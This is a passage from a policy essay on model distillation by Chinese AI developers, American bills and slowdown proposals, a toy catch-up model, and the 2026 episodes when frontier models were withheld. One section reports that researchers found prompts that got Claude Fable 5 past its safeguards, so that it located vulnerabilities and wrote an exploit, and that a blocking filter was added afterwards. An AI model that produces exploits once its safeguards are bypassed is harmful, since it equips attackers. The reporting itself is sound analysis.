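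Congress is considering a tougher measure, H.R. 8283. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously on 22 April, and the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that it would cost $35 million through 2031. According to FDD Action (2026), which supports the bill, the secretary of state would identify foreign companies that extract capabilities from closed American models, and the government would publish a list of them. The Commerce Department could then put those companies on its Entity List, which restricts exports to them, or the government could impose blocking sanctions, which freeze a company's American assets and bar Americans from dealing with it.

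The bill had apparently not become law by mid-November. *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026), a student opinion article published on 15 November, still urged the government to pass it and to put Chinese companies implicated in distillation on the Entity List. The Commerce Department's June order on Claude Fable 5 interrupted everyone's access to the model's outputs.

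Putting a company on the Entity List might not cut off its access to closed models. According to CNAS, the Commerce Department does not currently treat cloud computing or API outputs as items subject to export rules. A listed company could have trouble buying American chips but still be allowed under American export law to buy Claude's answers. CNAS therefore wants the president to declare a national emergency and forbid American companies from providing AI services to designated foreign companies. It would begin with blocking sanctions on resellers and a ban on services to Chinese developers, then extend those sanctions to the developers if they continued.

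In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI advised American companies to detect suspicious prompts, accounts and behaviour, to "subtly alter responses" for suspected distillers, and to share intelligence with one another and with cloud companies.

The experiments give little support to the second recommendation. Altering answers only for suspects would spare most customers, but in the example of 10 million accounts, more than four in five suspects would be innocent. These innocent customers might rely on a worse answer without knowing that anyone had changed it. The agencies also write that Chinese companies test the answers they receive for such countermeasures.

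Sharing intelligence looks more promising, because each company sees only part of a campaign. CNAS says uncertainty about competition and privacy law slows such sharing, and it wants official guidance that it is allowed. It proposes that companies exchange hashes, short codes calculated from suspicious prompts. Two companies could then discover that they had received the same prompt without showing it to each other.

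Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, reports on a newer bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, made public in October. It would have the government's standards institute, NIST, write voluntary standards for preventing distillation by companies from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing that open models depend on.

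The main dispute over H.R. 8283 is also about that definition. 何 (2026), in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, reports from Taipei that some experts think the bill relies too much on breaches of terms of service, which differ between companies and can change at any time. They want the definition to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. They also want the government to publish a summary of the evidence against every company it lists, and to explicitly protect open-source development and safety research. The dating errors in the agencies' advisory are a good argument for publishing the evidence.

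Nathan Lambert objects that broad rules against distillation would harm lawful research and American developers of open models, such as Ai2 and Nvidia, which use many of the same techniques as the accused companies. H.R. 8283 is narrower than the rules Lambert fears, because it covers only foreign companies that extract capabilities from closed American models. But providers might respond to political pressure by blocking anything that resembles distillation, and a university group that buys a million worked solutions could look much like a company doing the same.

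Toner (2026) warned the Senate that some defences could make American companies less competitive or draw resources away from other threats. She prefers measures that would be useful anyway, such as sharing threat intelligence and helping companies monitor misuse of their models.

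## What a frontier slowdown would do to the followers

Defences against distillation leave frontier companies free to train and sell better models, but a slowdown would give followers fewer improved models to learn from. People disagree about whether this would hold Chinese developers back or give them the lead. Both are possible, because a follower could progress more slowly without better models to distil and still overtake a leader that had stopped improving its own.

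### The proposals

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It drew 1,134 signatures on the first day, including that of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). The signatories warned that AI could soon advance "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI that automates AI research. They wanted these tools in case a slowdown became necessary, and did not ask for an immediate one (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

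In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that their governments then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. He wrote that pacing does not mean halting training. He thought that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, and that the United States would not necessarily lose its lead in a coordinated slowdown.

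*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines legislation that would include "speed limits" on AI systems that improve their successors. Anthropic also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). The company will now wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

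Hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. The limits would rise as confidence in safety grew, and Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would need safeguards in place before each increase. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity as a yardstick, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text and is calculated from the same −log q loss that developers minimise in pre-training.

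The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026) that Altman and Brockman did not explain how anyone would enforce the limits. Pachocki conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture much of what models gain by reasoning at length. Altman and Brockman want common standards so that cautious companies do not fall behind careless ones. If only American companies accept the standards, they will protect those companies from one another but not from a Chinese follower.

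### The case that everyone would slow down

In August 2026, the newsletter mtslive asked in *America First* whether the United States could slow AI progress everywhere by slowing its own. If Chinese developers make progress mainly by learning from public American models, slower progress on those models would slow the Chinese ones too, and China could not overtake the United States. The slowdown would then not need a treaty, which is useful because treaties are slow and often fail. Most people assume that a treaty would be necessary because China would otherwise overtake the United States.

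The essay adds that American companies could slow the release of new capabilities more than their internal work. The public frontier would then move more slowly while the United States kept its lead.

mtslive calls all of this speculation, and its evidence is thin. It relies partly on Gavin Leech's guesses about Kimi K3, but even if these are right, most of that model's gains would survive the loss of the teacher. The essay also acknowledges that Chinese developers invented techniques that American companies now use. It proposes measuring how much of each foreign release depends on public American models.

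### The case that the followers would take the lead

The opposite view has more supporters in Washington. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports that the House speaker, Mike Johnson, said in September that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. President Trump responded to Amodei's first essay by saying that whoever wins AI, wins.

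Leavy (2026) takes Trump's side in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. He sees two ways to win, by reaching superintelligence first or by owning the open-weight model that everyone else builds on, and argues that Amodei's plan would hurt America's chances of both. He thinks China already leads in open models, because users downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models three billion times in six months. That figure probably overstates the number of users, since one team can download the same model many times for free, but it does suggest that many developers already know how to use a Chinese model and could easily switch to one.

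Low prices could also attract customers. Wu (2026) argues in *Are the US' AI models better than China's?* that China is reducing the profits of premium AI with models that are cheap enough and good enough for most uses. An American slowdown would help this strategy because the cheap models would no longer have to keep up with improving frontier models.

This view also requires Chinese developers to be able to advance without American models. CEPA, a think tank that studies transatlantic policy, argues that they can. It expects China to reach advanced AI within a few years, whatever mix of distillation, new designs and engineering went into R1 and K3. Analysts cited in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) do not think distillation alone explains Chinese progress, and also point to efficiency. But none of this shows how fast Chinese developers would move on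 their own, and they could take three times as long to reach today's frontier without help.

Beijing has shown no interest in joining a slowdown. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) report that China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call as fearmongering. Singer thinks this could change once Chinese companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and they want Washington to use threats to obtain a mutual deal.

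### Can China be both a copier and a threat?

In a July statement on open-weight models, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Amodei warned that authoritarian governments might build models "more powerful than those built by the US" and called for a crackdown on distillation. mtslive sees an apparent tension between the two, because if Chinese models are copies, it is hard to see how they could become better than the originals.

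Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, also contains both arguments. Anthropic writes that Chinese developers have stayed close to the frontier by getting round chip controls and distilling American models. In one of the paper's two scenarios, the American government tightens chip controls, disrupts distillation and promotes American AI abroad, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028. In the other, the government does nothing and the two countries are roughly level.

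The paper's introduction says that Chinese companies could even overtake America in the second future, but the detailed description leaves them a few months behind, roughly where they are now. The paper barely explains how they would pass the frontier, other than by acquiring more chips.

Anthropic's paper assumes in both futures that the United States keeps developing AI at full speed, so we can't use it to predict what an American slowdown would do. Amodei's later essays propose a slowdown, but he still opposes a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

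The two arguments are compatible because they describe different conditions. A company that learns from the leader can stay a few months behind for as long as the leader keeps improving. If the leader stops improving, the company will learn all it can from the leader and then continue at whatever speed it can manage alone, eventually overtaking the leader even if its progress is slow.

### Three restrictions

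A "slowdown" can mean several things, with different effects on followers:

- **Training stops.** Frontier companies stop making better models but keep selling the ones they have. A strict limit on capability would have this effect for as long as it stayed in place.
- **New models are withheld.** Companies continue training but do not sell the results. The public frontier stops while the internal one advances.
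- **Followers are shut out.** Companies train and sell better models as usual, but followers can't use them. This is the aim of the measures against distillation, and Anthropic's plan for a long lead depends partly on it.

When followers are shut out, other customers can still buy the best American model and have no new reason to leave. But if training stops or companies withhold new models, those customers have only an ageing product while its competitors improve.

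### A simple calculation

The following calculation, which is not fitted to data, illustrates how a frontier slowdown's effect on a follower depends on the follower's own speed.

Measure capability in months of normal frontier progress, so that in ordinary times the frontier advances by one month every month. While the follower is behind, its speed is

a + b × gap

A follower's speed is a + b × gap, where a is the progress it makes without frontier models and b × gap is what it gains by learning from better models. A larger gap means there is more to learn. Once the follower is ahead, it has no better model to learn from, so its speed is a.

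Suppose the follower stays four months behind, the lag Epoch AI estimated for open-weight models in early 2026. It then moves as fast as the frontier, so a + 4b = 1, and b = (1 − a)/4. The follower gets a fifth of its progress from frontier models if a is 0.8, and four fifths if a is 0.2. Nathan Lambert's and Helen Toner's view that distillation is not the main cause of the catch-up suggests a value of a above 0.5, while the American security agencies' description of distillation as the "critical core" suggests a lower one.

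tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capabilities in a similar way. They separate homegrown capabilities from those derived from the United States, and ask what the gap would look like if American companies slowed down. Their US-derived group includes smuggled chips, though, and a Chinese company that has smuggled chips keeps them when American companies stop training. In this calculation, such chips therefore count towards a.

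### If training stops

When the frontier freezes but remains available, the gap shrinks at a rate of a + b × gap. Starting from four months, the gap after t months is

gap = (4/(1 − a)) · e^(−bt) − 4a/(1 − a)

It reaches zero when e^(bt) = 1/a, or after

t = 4 ln(1/a)/(1 − a) months

| | a = 0.8 | a = 0.5 | a = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months until the follower draws level | 4.5 | 5.5 | 8.0 |
| Follower's lead after a year | 6.0 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
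| Progress the follower loses in that year | 2.0 | 4.8 | 7.2 |

The last row compares each follower's progress with what it would have made if the frontier had kept moving. The most dependent follower loses 7.2 of its usual 12 months of progress to the freeze, but it still catches up with the frozen frontier after eight months and finishes the year slightly ahead.

The three followers catch up with the leader within a few months of one another because they all start with four months of the leader's progress still to learn from. On the first day of the freeze, each is moving as fast as before. The freeze slows them only as the gap closes, and each follower's speed then falls to a, the rate of progress it makes on its own. Only a follower with a equal to zero would never catch up.

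If the leader stopped training and also shut followers out completely, the followers would have to cover the four months at speed a, which would take 5, 8 or 20 months. The shutout would therefore gain the leader only about two weeks against a mostly independent follower, but a year against the most dependent one.

### If the frontier only slows

Amodei's plan would slow the frontier without stopping it, which can give a different result. Let the frontier move at speed s, where 1 is normal and s is less than 1. If s is greater than a, the follower never catches up, and the gap settles at

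4(s − a)/(1 − a)

If s is less than a, the follower passes the leader. If the leader slows to half speed (s = 0.5), a follower with a = 0.2 ends up 1.5 months of normal progress behind, which the slower leader takes three months to cover. A follower with a = 0.8 passes the leader after about ten months.

The slowest pace a leader can keep up indefinitely without being passed is therefore the follower's speed. Suppose that models are a year of normal progress away from some critical level of capability. At 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 times normal speed, the leader would reach that level after 15, 24 and 60 months, gaining 3, 12 and 48 months by slowing down.

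This bears on a dispute between Amodei and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so the slowdown would probably need an international agreement. He wants an immediate pause to buy time and show China that the United States is serious. If negotiations failed and China were determined to race, he would resume development "as slowly as possible without losing to China".

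In the calculation, Lifland's fallback means moving at speed a. If a is 0.8, that would gain only about three months in the example, much less than Amodei wants and far less than Lifland thinks necessary. If a is 0.5, Amodei could just barely get his extra year without an agreement. Gaining the many years Lifland wants would require either a very dependent follower or China's cooperation.

With a = 0.5, shutting followers out completely would let the leader take 32 months to reach the critical level instead of 24, because it could use up its four-month lead while the follower covered the same distance alone. tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation because they think it may contribute a lot to Chinese models and would be relatively easy to fix. The weak results of most defences so far cast doubt on how easy it would be.

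Short delays narrow the gap much less. If every frontier company paused for six weeks, the length of Anthropic's delay, the gap would fall from 4 months to about 2.7 or 2.8 for all three values of a, and would widen again after they resumed. Anthropic's delay alone should have a smaller effect, because other American companies are still training. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that concern for AI safety affects the race so little that even the direction of the effect is uncertain. That is plausible for evaluators and two-week waits, but not for a year-long freeze.

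### If new models are withheld or followers are shut out

If the leading companies keep training but release nothing new, the follower learns from the last public model and catches up with it in 4.5 to 8 months, just as it would if they had stopped training. Meanwhile, the leaders' internal models keep improving. The table compares the follower after a year with the leader's best model, public or not.

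| Restriction | a = 0.8 | a = 0.5 | a = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training stops | 6.0 months ahead | 3.2 months ahead | 0.8 months ahead |
| New models withheld | 6.0 months behind | 8.8 months behind | 11.2 months behind |
| Followers shut out | 6.4 months behind | 10.0 months behind | 13.6 months behind |

Withholding comes closest to what mtslive has in mind, and it does slow the follower while increasing the American lead. After the follower catches up with the public frontier, the internal gap grows by 1 − a months every month. But customers can't buy the internal model. Within eight months, the follower's model would be at least as good as the best American one on sale, even though the United States was further ahead than before.

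Shutting followers out widens the gap slightly more than withholding models does, because followers cannot learn even from the last public model. For the most independent follower, the difference is under half a month. Shutting followers out also lets the leader keep selling its best models, so it seems the better option if it can be enforced. Withholding is much easier to enforce, because nobody else can distil a model that only the company uses.

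Anthropic forecasts a lead of 12 to 24 months. Starting from a four-month gap in May 2026, shutting followers out completely would produce a 12-month lead after two years if a is about 0.67, and a 24-month lead if a is about 0.17. Anthropic also counts on tighter chip controls, which would lower a. A 12-month lead therefore doesn't require followers to depend heavily on American models, but a 24-month lead does, unless chip controls cause most of the followers' slowdown.

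### If the customers leave

Displaced demand would raise the follower's own speed from a to a + d. Before the restriction, the follower moved at speed 1, with 1 − a of that coming from its teacher. Without the teacher, it would be faster than before only if d were greater than 1 − a, so new revenue, engineers and investment would have to more than replace what the teacher supplied.

For a follower with a = 0.8, this means increasing its own progress by a quarter. A follower with a = 0.5 would have to double its own progress, and one with a = 0.2 would have to increase it fivefold. Displaced demand is therefore most dangerous to the leader when the follower was not very dependent to begin with.

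A smaller d still shortens the time the leader stays ahead. If training stops and d is 0.2 from the first day, the three followers catch up after 3.6, 4.3 and 5.5 months instead of 4.5, 5.5 and 8. The first follower then continues at its old speed, and the other two at 0.7 and 0.4. In practice the increase would come later, because customers have little reason to leave until the follower's model is nearly as good, and turning revenue into better models takes time.

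Followers would also have trouble using the new demand. Anthropic's *2028* paper points out that companies need chips to serve customers as well as to train models. A company with a fixed supply that gains a million users may have to take chips away from training, so d could be negative at first. Export controls make it difficult to buy more chips. Brookings compares Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years with the $650 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend in 2026 alone. On average, each American company would spend about nine times as much per year as Alibaba.

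Open weights remove part of the problem, because users can run the model on their own chips or rent it from an American cloud company. But the developer may then earn nothing from those users. A follower could gain most of the world's users this way and still be short of money for its next training run. The leader could also defend its market by lowering prices. If it stopped training, it would have many spare chips to serve customers cheaply.

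### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation treats the frontier as a single company. If Anthropic stopped and OpenAI did not, followers would still have a frontier model to distill from, and many of Anthropic's customers would move to OpenAI before considering a Chinese model. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes why this makes companies reluctant to slow down, since none can risk doing so alone. Leicht points out that part of the industry does not support pacing and that antitrust law might be used to stop companies from coordinating.

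It also ignores ideas that spread without access to a model, through papers, hiring and public demonstrations. A follower without access would therefore move faster than *a*. Withholding a model hides more, particularly if the company doesn't reveal what the model can do. Theft could overturn the result, since a follower that stole an internal model's weights would close the gap in a day.

Another assumption is that the follower's speed stays the same, although it may depend on computing power. If each step past the frontier takes more compute than the last, a company that is short of chips will slow down just when it has to lead. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The AI Futures Project describes a scenario in which China stays three to six months behind through 2028 and never closes the gap, despite stealing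 American secrets, because it lacks computing power. But the United States is still racing in that scenario. If the frontier stopped moving, a shortage of chips would delay a follower from reaching it but would not prevent it.

AI that does AI research could change the numbers more than anything else. Anthropic is developing its systems twice as fast as last year, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). If a company withholds its best model but uses it for research, the internal frontier will move faster than one month per month, and the gap will grow faster than the table shows. A follower's own models could speed up its research in the same way, which would raise *a* as they improved. Until they did, losing American coding agents as well as the training data would lower *a*.

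Finally, the calculation lets the follower learn from the leader but doesn't let the leader learn from the follower. A leader that had stopped could start again after being passed, with far more chips than the company now ahead of it. If that company had released its weights, the former leader could train on the model's full probabilities, which would give it a better teacher than followers have now.

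## What happened when frontier models were withheld

Companies and governments have cut off access to frontier models at least four times since 2024. None of these episodes visibly slowed the open-weight developers. The one in June 2026 coincided with a sudden rise in the use of a Chinese model, but most of that rise probably had other causes.

| Episode | Who lost access | What followers could still use |
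|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API, from July 2024 | Users in China | OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud or resellers |
| Claude, from September 2025 | Chinese-owned companies anywhere | Claude through resellers, and other companies' models |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 7 April to 9 June 2026 | Everyone except selected organisations | Older Claude models and new public releases |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June to 1 July 2026 | Everyone, though some American organisations regained Mythos 5 early | All other Claude models |

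### The regional cut-offs

OpenAI had never officially offered its API in China, but it did little to stop developers there from using it until it began blocking them on 9 July 2024. Alibaba, Baidu and Zhipu AI (known abroad as Z.ai) offered free tokens to developers who switched. They evidently expected developers to look for a replacement, though the offers don't show how many they gained.

*How far behind is open-source AI?* tracks open-weight models on the Artificial Analysis index and finds the widest gap, 9.8 months, at the release of DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, five months after the block began. The gap later shrank to between two and three and a half months with the block still in place, which weakens the case that the block deprived followers of a teacher model.

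The block was also incomplete. Microsoft continued to offer OpenAI's models to business customers in China, and Microsoft researchers reportedly saw people with alleged ties to DeepSeek taking data through OpenAI's API that same year. The lag of open-weight models is a poor measure of the block's effect, because the best open-weight model in the summer of 2024 was Meta's Llama 3.1, and a block on China could not have affected Meta.

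In September 2025, Anthropic extended its own ban on China to companies anywhere that are more than half owned by Chinese companies. This barred access through foreign subsidiaries, but Chinese developers apparently found other ways to get it. If Anthropic's later accusations are right, Alibaba alone collected 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in the spring of 2026.

Chinese developers kept up with the frontier after this ban. In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's best model gained 10.4 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) between 5 September 2025 and 20 April 2026, and Z.ai's gained 8.6 between 30 September and 7 April. At its recent pace of 14 points a year, the frontier would have gained about 9 points in the first period and 7 in the second. Some of Moonshot's gain came from adding reasoning to its model, and the score of Z.ai's September model is quite uncertain.

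The average lag grew slightly, from three months (January 2023 to October 2025) to four months (early 2026). That could reflect a weaker teacher model, but changing the definition of "level" shifts Epoch AI's estimate by two months, which is more than the increase.

### Mythos Preview and the Chinese reaction

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had a similar tool. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* translates several Chinese reactions. The most pessimistic came from Founder Park, a Chinese publication for start-up founders, which called it an illusion that Chinese companies would soon catch up. It argued that if the best models were no longer on sale, trailing companies could not distil them and would struggle even with "finding out how flagship AI works or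 how it solves problems". Founder Park also expected American companies to become more secretive internally.

Analysts in China for the consulting firm IDC worried instead that Chinese security firms would have to find flaws themselves in software that Chinese banks, hospitals and power companies rely on, while Anthropic's partners could use Mythos Preview to repair the same software.

Competitors can still learn something from a model they can't use. The Chinese technology account Cyber Zen Heart noted that Anthropic had withheld its strongest model while telling everyone exactly how strong it was. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* reports that the security firms Vidoc and Aisle then got comparable results on the same software by running several older open-weight models together. R Street, a think tank that opposes restrictions on open models, concludes that Anthropic had limited access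 to the model but not to the capability. This conclusion goes too far, because finding flaws in software where Anthropic has just reported some is easier than working out where to look. But the firms' results do show that an announcement can help others reproduce a result.

Followers also had other models to distill from. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 a week after that. GPT-5.5 Pro scores 159.4 on the ECI, while scaling01 estimates 161 for Mythos Preview, a gap of about six weeks of frontier progress. Anthropic accuses Alibaba of distilling Claude from 22 April to 5 June, which covers most of the period when Anthropic was withholding Mythos Preview. If the accusation is right, a major follower was distilling Claude without access to its best version.

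The open-weight models released that April came too early to show any effect of withholding Mythos. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 less than two weeks after the Mythos announcement, and DeepSeek released V4 Pro the same month, so both companies must have done most of the training beforehand. *How far behind is open-source AI?* found that V4 Pro was only 2.2 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, the smallest gap on record at the time of its comparison. These figures include only frontier models with enough public test results, which leaves out some of the strongest unreleased ones, so withholding a model can make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are.

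Kimi K3.1 Pro probably passed Mythos Preview's level by November, seven months after Mythos Preview was announced. The usual lag is about four months, and a longer one is what we would expect if followers need access to a model to learn from it. But the lag is just under five months, close to normal, if counted from 9 June, when Anthropic released Fable 5 with similar abilities. Nobody knows when Moonshot reached that level, because it released nothing between K3 in July and K3.1 Pro that would narrow down the date. The timing is therefore at most weak evidence that withholding Mythos Preview slowed Moonshot down.

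Withholding Mythos Preview did not obviously drive customers elsewhere, since ordinary customers had never had it and could keep using the Claude models they already had. Founder Park had hoped that companies would still need to sell their best models to make money, and Anthropic began selling one to the public after nine weeks.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 went to trusted security partners. On 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check customers' nationality, so it switched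 both models off for everyone.

The government never published the order, but a US official confirmed to reporters that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). *当Fable 5全球下架，GLM 5.2逼近Opus 4.8“意义重大”*, by the Chinese financial journalist 赵, cites Bloomberg as reporting that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saw an "unacceptable risk" that foreign military intelligence would use the models, and required a licence before Anthropic could give any foreigner access. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that Commerce often sends such private letters about chip exports, but had never sent one this broad.

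The known reasons for the order concerned cybersecurity, not distillation. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers had found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code to exploit one of them. Anthropic says several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit. A Chinese model therefore already had the ability that had worried the US government.

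On 26 June, the government restored access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks a larger number of harmless coding requests, which go to Claude Opus 4.8 instead.

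The US government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). So for a short time, the newest models from two frontier companies were restricted, while their previous models remained on sale.

### GLM-5.2

Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 on 13 June, the day after Anthropic switched off Fable 5. *China's Zhipu AI sparks new 'DeepSeek moment' with cost-effective coding model* (Shen, 2026) quotes Matt Velloso, a former vice-president at Meta and Google DeepMind, calling it the "first open model that passes the bar as a daily driver" for coding. On FrontierSWE, a test of long programming tasks, GLM-5.2 scored 74.4 to Claude Opus 4.8's 75.1. On the harder SWE-Marathon, it scored 13 to Opus's 26.

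The Chinese AI news site 新智元 reports in *Fable 5突遭下架，GLM-5.2全量开放* (2026) that subscribers had been testing GLM-5.2 for about two days, so the launch was not a response to the order. Z.ai also can't have trained it on much Fable 5 output, because Fable 5 had been public for only about three days before Anthropic switched it off. We therefore can't infer from GLM-5.2 what effect losing Fable 5 as a teacher would have.

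GLM-5.2 could still have attracted Fable 5's users, and investors seem to have thought so. On Monday 15 June, Z.ai's shares rose as much as 48% and were up about 28% at midday. In *Anthropic's AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* (Shen, 2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society says the rally shows that "the market immediately understood the opening" Anthropic had created.

Investors had other reasons to buy the shares. Chang (2026), in *Zhipu AI's stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source*, links the rise to Z.ai's plan to release the model's weights, and says Chinese companies are attracting users put off by American prices. A GLM subscription cost a tenth as much as Anthropic's premium plans. The order and the launch happened over the same weekend, so their effects on Monday's share price can't be separated. A higher share price pays for more training only if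 the company sells new shares.

### Where the users went

The best usage figures come from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send requests to hundreds of models. The blog post *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) used OpenRouter's data to compare how many prompt tokens each company's models received. The table groups the published percentage shares.

| | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
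|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1 | 20.7 | 17.7 | 17.6 |
| OpenAI and Google | 13.9 | 11.6 | 12.0 | 11.8 |
| Z.ai | 0 | 0 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent | 66.8 | 67.6 | 62.5 | 59.1 |
| All tokens (trillions) | 24 | 29 | 32 | 32 |

The post concludes that Z.ai took most of the share Anthropic lost, but the zeros in the Z.ai row are a mistake. The post's daily figures show that the previous model, GLM-5.1, received about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, or nearly 2% of the total. The weekly shares seem to count only GLM-5.2. With both models included, Z.ai's share rose from nearly 2% to about 7%.

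That is still a large increase, but Anthropic's losses can't explain much of it. Anthropic's traffic fell by 0.32 trillion tokens, from 5.95 trillion in the week of Fable 5's launch to 5.63 trillion in the last week of June. Z.ai gained about 1.9 trillion over the same period. Even if every token Anthropic lost went to Z.ai, they would make up only a sixth of its gain. The four other Chinese companies lost 8.5 points of share, much more than Anthropic's 3.1.

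This comparison may understate the effect, because Anthropic might have kept growing if Fable 5 had stayed on sale. If it had kept its 20.7% share, it would have received about a trillion more tokens in the last week of June. But that share included usage from people trying a new model in its first days. Anthropic was receiving about 4.6 trillion tokens a week before the launch, and it received more than that during the blackout.

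Z.ai's daily traffic did not rise when Fable 5 disappeared. It was 42 billion tokens on 13 June, 36 billion on the 14th and 50 billion on Monday the 15th, all below the usual level. It jumped to 262 billion on the 16th and 600 billion on the 17th, as Z.ai made GLM-5.2 more widely available and released its weights. Some developers may have been waiting for a good replacement for Fable 5, though they could have used Claude Opus 4.8 in the meantime. A cheap, strong new model also attracts users when nobody restricts its rivals. Chinese models' share of the world market rose from 3% to 13% within two months of DeepSeek R1's release, when no American company had withdrawn a model, according to figures from the think tank RAND that the post cites from Reuters.

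OpenRouter's customers also aren't typical. They can change models easily, and many had already chosen Chinese ones, which had reached a reported 61% market share on OpenRouter by February, before Anthropic withheld either model (Gülen, 2026, *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter*). Most of Anthropic's customers use its app or buy directly from it, so they don't appear in the data. The research firm Forrester thought Anthropic's direct losses were limited because Fable 5 had been on sale for only 72 hours, too short for large companies to build it into their products.

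R Street argues that the shutdown pushed users towards Chinese models and showed them that Washington could switch off American ones. It gives no usage figures for the first claim, which the OpenRouter data support only modestly. The second effect could matter more in the long run. A company that adds GLM-5.2 as a backup may hardly use it now but could move much more work to it during a longer shutdown. The June data end before Fable 5 returned, so they can't show how many developers kept using GLM-5.2 afterwards.

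### Hacking skills, a longer restriction

Providers have restricted advanced hacking help for longer than they have withheld any of these models. Fable 5 still blocks many cybersecurity requests now that it is back on sale, and Anthropic still limits access to Mythos 5. If losing access to closed models' outputs slows the progress of open-weight models, it should slow their progress in hacking first.

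Open-weight models are further behind in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index in October, only matched the closed models of six to seven months earlier. British and American government testers found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models at exploiting software flaws. The Decoder suggested that this fitted the claim that Moonshot had distilled Fable 5. Fable 5 refuses many hacking requests, so a company that distilled it would have got little hacking material.

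Open-weight models already lagged closed ones in hacking skills by six to ten months through most of 2025, before Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, so the restrictions can't have created the lag. By mid-2026 it had narrowed. AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well on short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, and about as well at attacking simulated networks as Opus 4.5, released the previous November. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a set of long hacking scenarios on which every model tested had scored zero at the end of 2025. Closed models began to solve some of them in early 2026, and Kimi K3 did so by the summer.

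This evidence doesn't rule out an effect from the restrictions, since the lag might have narrowed further without them. Chinese developers may also put less effort into hacking skills because fewer customers pay for them.

### Too short to show an effect

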